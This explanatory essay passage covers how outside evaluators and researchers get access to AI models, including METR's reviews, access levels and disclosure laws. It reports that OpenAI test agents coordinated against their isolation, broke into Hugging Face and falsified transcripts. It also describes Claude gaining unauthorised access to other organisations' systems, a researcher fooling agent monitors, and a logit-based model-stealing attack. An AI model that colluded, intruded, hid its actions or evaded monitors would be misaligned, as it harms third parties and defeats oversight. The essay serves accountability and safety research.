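| Evaluators embedded in the company | Whatever their permissions allow | That nothing important lies in the systems and records they can't reach |

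Sending in a program works well for a planned test such as activation patching, because the researcher can specify every step in advance. Exploration is harder this way because someone studying an attribution graph may test and revise a hypothesis dozens of times, and each round would have to go through the developer's staff. The developer would also learn what the researcher suspects. In a secure room, researchers can follow up a surprising result at once and rerun anything they doubt.

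Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access gives developers too much power, since they decide who gets access. He suggested that governments or independent bodies set the rules, which could include a minimum level of access for outside interpretability tests. He also proposed a shared platform where independent experts would decide who can study each model.

### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

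Researchers can already run remote experiments on the internals of models with public weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps very large models running on shared computers. Researchers access them through a software library called NNsight.

A researcher writes the steps of an experiment on a laptop as if the model were there, such as running an input, replacing an activation and saving a score. NNsight records these steps as a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, which performs them while the hosted model runs and returns only the saved values. Several people can share one running copy of the model because each experiment affects only its own run. This access is enough for probes, activation patching and testing features from a sparse autoencoder.

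The laptop never holds the weights, so a provider could use the same design for a closed model. The provider would have to limit what each program can send back, which matters less when the weights are public. A closed model with a trillion weights of two bytes each would take up 2 terabytes. If a research team could take out 10 megabytes a day, copying the weights would take about 550 years. That limit would still leave room for a patching experiment, which needs to return only a few numbers.

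Results from an open model don't explain a closed one, even if the two make identical decisions. The lender's toy model in the opening section has the overall formula 2I − 2D − L − 5P. Suppose a public model reaches the same score by a different route:

- unit 1 = I − D
- unit 2 = L + 5P
- score = (2 × unit 1) − unit 2

The two models agree on every applicant's score. In the public model, all 5 points for the postcode pass through unit 2, while in the lender's model, 3 pass through unit 2 and 2 through unit 1. An expert who patched only the public model would describe it correctly but would be wrong about the lender's. Two real language models would also disagree on some decisions. Work on open models can show that a method is sound and suggest where to look, but someone still has to repeat the experiment on the model that made the decision.

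### How much access evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outsiders who test new models for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training, and the model's written reasoning | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, safeguards | At least 20 |
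| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Detailed methods behind the company's own tests | At least 20 |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients, which evaluators can view and change | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports | More than 20 |

Evaluators get access to activations only at AL3, so an evaluator at AL1 or AL2 could not use any of the four methods. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. They call AL3 experimental and suggest it for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the results. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

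Evaluators have also had little time. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 before release had about a week. Better access can partly make up for this, because output probabilities give more information per query than a single answer. Documents make up less well for a lack of access to a model's internals, because a deliberately hidden behaviour may be very hard to find from outside, even with the full training data.

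Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessors have the same access as any customer. The few with more access work under confidential contracts, and the developer can influence the timing and scope of their work and what they publish. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which rank audits by how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors would examine the whole company and see more non-public information. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

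The same paper recommends a body to oversee auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the company they audit. It cites the collapse of Enron as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients.

Brundage and colleagues count an audit by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report arguing that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR went further in its 2026 investigations.

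### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In response, METR called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, or at least to review the companies' own investigations, according to The Decoder.

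OpenAI then admitted three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms:

- They had six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. The original plan was for two days.
- They would answer seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added.
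- They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they concealed their actions. They did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

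OpenAI was otherwise generous with access. It supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, more than 70,000 of the messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions at length. METR took no payment.

The investigators also tested whether the records were complete. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI added a second set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.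 To hide an agent from this test, someone would have had to alter the transcripts and the board messages consistently. OpenAI supplied both, so the test made selective disclosure harder but did not rule it out.

The agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. Most transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

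The report is therefore better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. Wijk and colleagues inferred from the written reasoning that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their test. But written reasoning can leave out a cause, as the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues showed. Without access to the main model, the investigators couldn't change its instructions and see whether it still joined the attack, let alone trace the computations behind that choice. OpenAI says it encrypted the model rather than deleting it, so someone could still try both.

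The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty quotations, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues say it redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They also disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their findings. American air crash investigators can subpoena evidence, so they have less reason to worry about being invited back.

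### What Anthropic withheld from the public

Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether "misaligned" models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, could cause a catastrophe. The argument rests on eight claims, some about what the models can do and others about safeguards, such as software that monitors the models' work inside the company. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave METR the internal one.

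Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they based this conclusion mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

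According to METR, anyone who read only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring. METR could not show readers the examples. It also worked only from the internal report and could not search Anthropic's records to find out whether the examples were typical. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

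METR had reviewed a similar report in March. For the resulting *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the report's public version and answered more than two dozen questions. In both this review and the October one, the outsiders' main advantage over the public was being able to read what the company had removed.

A METR investigation later in the year had deeper access but heavier redaction. A team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw internal performance data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimates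 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis.

The public can read METR's conclusion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but not most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic differ on the threshold, and readers can't fully judge who is right.

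### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei cited the precedent of bank regulators, who sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

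METR had already tried something similar earlier in the year, when one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour (METR, 2026). Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attempt. METR concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard. Reading a description of the software would not have been enough to establish these findings.

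Preparing for outside researchers can also show a company what it has missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

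In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. These ties don't seem to have silenced METR, since its October review was not deferential. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR couldn't stop it.

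Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and let METR study internal models and their raw written reasoning. In all these projects, METR's evidence came mainly from documents, transcripts, interviews and tests of behaviour. An embedded evaluator could in principle trace a decision through a model, but would need permission to run experiments on the model's activations.

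### The developers' case against deeper access

The most serious risk for a developer is that someone steals the weights. Structured access reduces this risk by keeping the weights on the developer's own machines. Charnock and colleagues add safeguards that are routine in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator does, and escorts for visitors.

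An outsider can also learn about a model through its interface. The last step of a language model might multiply 8,192 activations by a table of weights to produce a logit for each of 100,000 possible word fragments. Whatever the prompt, each list of 100,000 logits is then a mixture of the same 8,192 patterns. Someone who collects 10,000 lists will find that only 8,192 are independent, and so learn the model's width. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this to recover essentially the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20.

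The attack recovered only one layer, and a provider can block it by restricting queries or the detail in each reply. An interface that returns raw activations would reveal the model's width immediately. A provider that wants to keep the width secret could run the experiment itself and return only the change in the score. Competitors can also train models on a rival's outputs, which is why Shevlane recommends limiting the number of queries. But any paying customer can collect outputs, so a few hundred test runs for a disputed decision would add little to that risk.

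Knowledge in people's heads is harder to control. An evaluator who works for several developers may carry an idea from one to another without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving each person only the information they need. This reduces the problem but makes it harder for anyone to form a complete view.

User privacy is a good reason to limit access to customers' conversations, which can contain medical or financial details. But a person contesting a decision can consent to the use of her own application, so privacy is a weak reason to refuse to explain that decision. Privacy also did not obstruct the Hugging Face inquiry, whose transcripts came from tests rather than customers.

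A more practical difficulty is the time that access takes. Staff have to prepare data, supervise visitors and answer questions, and a long evaluation can delay a release. The developer may also change the model during the evaluation, so that the evaluators test a different version from the one customers receive. Charnock and colleagues think that standard terms and a single contact person would save time. These measures might make several inquiries a year feasible, but not an investigation on the scale of METR's for every refused loan.

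### What the rules require

Providers can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations under the Code. For monitoring after release, evaluators should get the model's written reasoning and its versions with the fewest safeguards.

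"Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match their three levels of access to these meanings. On their reading, black-box access is the minimum, though it may not always be enough. If best practice means what most companies do, companies help keep the minimum low by all withholding activations. The AI Office can demand deeper access under its separate powers, but it would do so as a regulator, not on behalf of independent researchers.

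California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets from these documents, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and must keep the full text for five years. METR had to negotiate a comparable right to tell readers about Anthropic's redactions.

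Federal law could displace some of this. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) dates from July 2026, and a draft bill by Anthropic has since leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz doubted that the draft was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its disclosure rules, developers could again decide what to tell the public about outside evaluation.

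### Could a refused applicant use this access?

Access granted for safety research would probably not help the refused loan applicant directly. Safety evaluators study what a model might do across many situations, often before its release, but the applicant needs to know what one version did with her application and the lender's instructions. Evaluators also usually accept limits on how they may use what they see, and an evaluator who helped people sue a developer would risk losing access.

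The technical arrangements could help her more. Her expert could write a patching program for the provider to run, perhaps supervised by a court-appointed expert. For the toy model, the program would need to return only the four scores in the opening section's patching table, which would show how much of the postcode's effect passed through each unit without revealing the rest of the model. With a real language model, her expert would first have to work out which components to test, which might take many rounds.

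An applicant would also need stronger rights than METR had. OpenAI chose to admit the investigators, did not give them access to the main model and could redact their report. The applicant would need an order requiring the provider to preserve and run the right model, and allowing her expert to give the court the full results.

Safety research might still help her get such an order. If evaluators published a test showing that a model gave lower loan ratings to certain postcodes, she would have a specific reason to ask for an experiment on her refusal. Martell Chubbs lost his request for TrueAllele's source code because he couldn't give such a reason. But under terms like those METR accepted, a provider could remove any details of the test that weren't already public from the published report.
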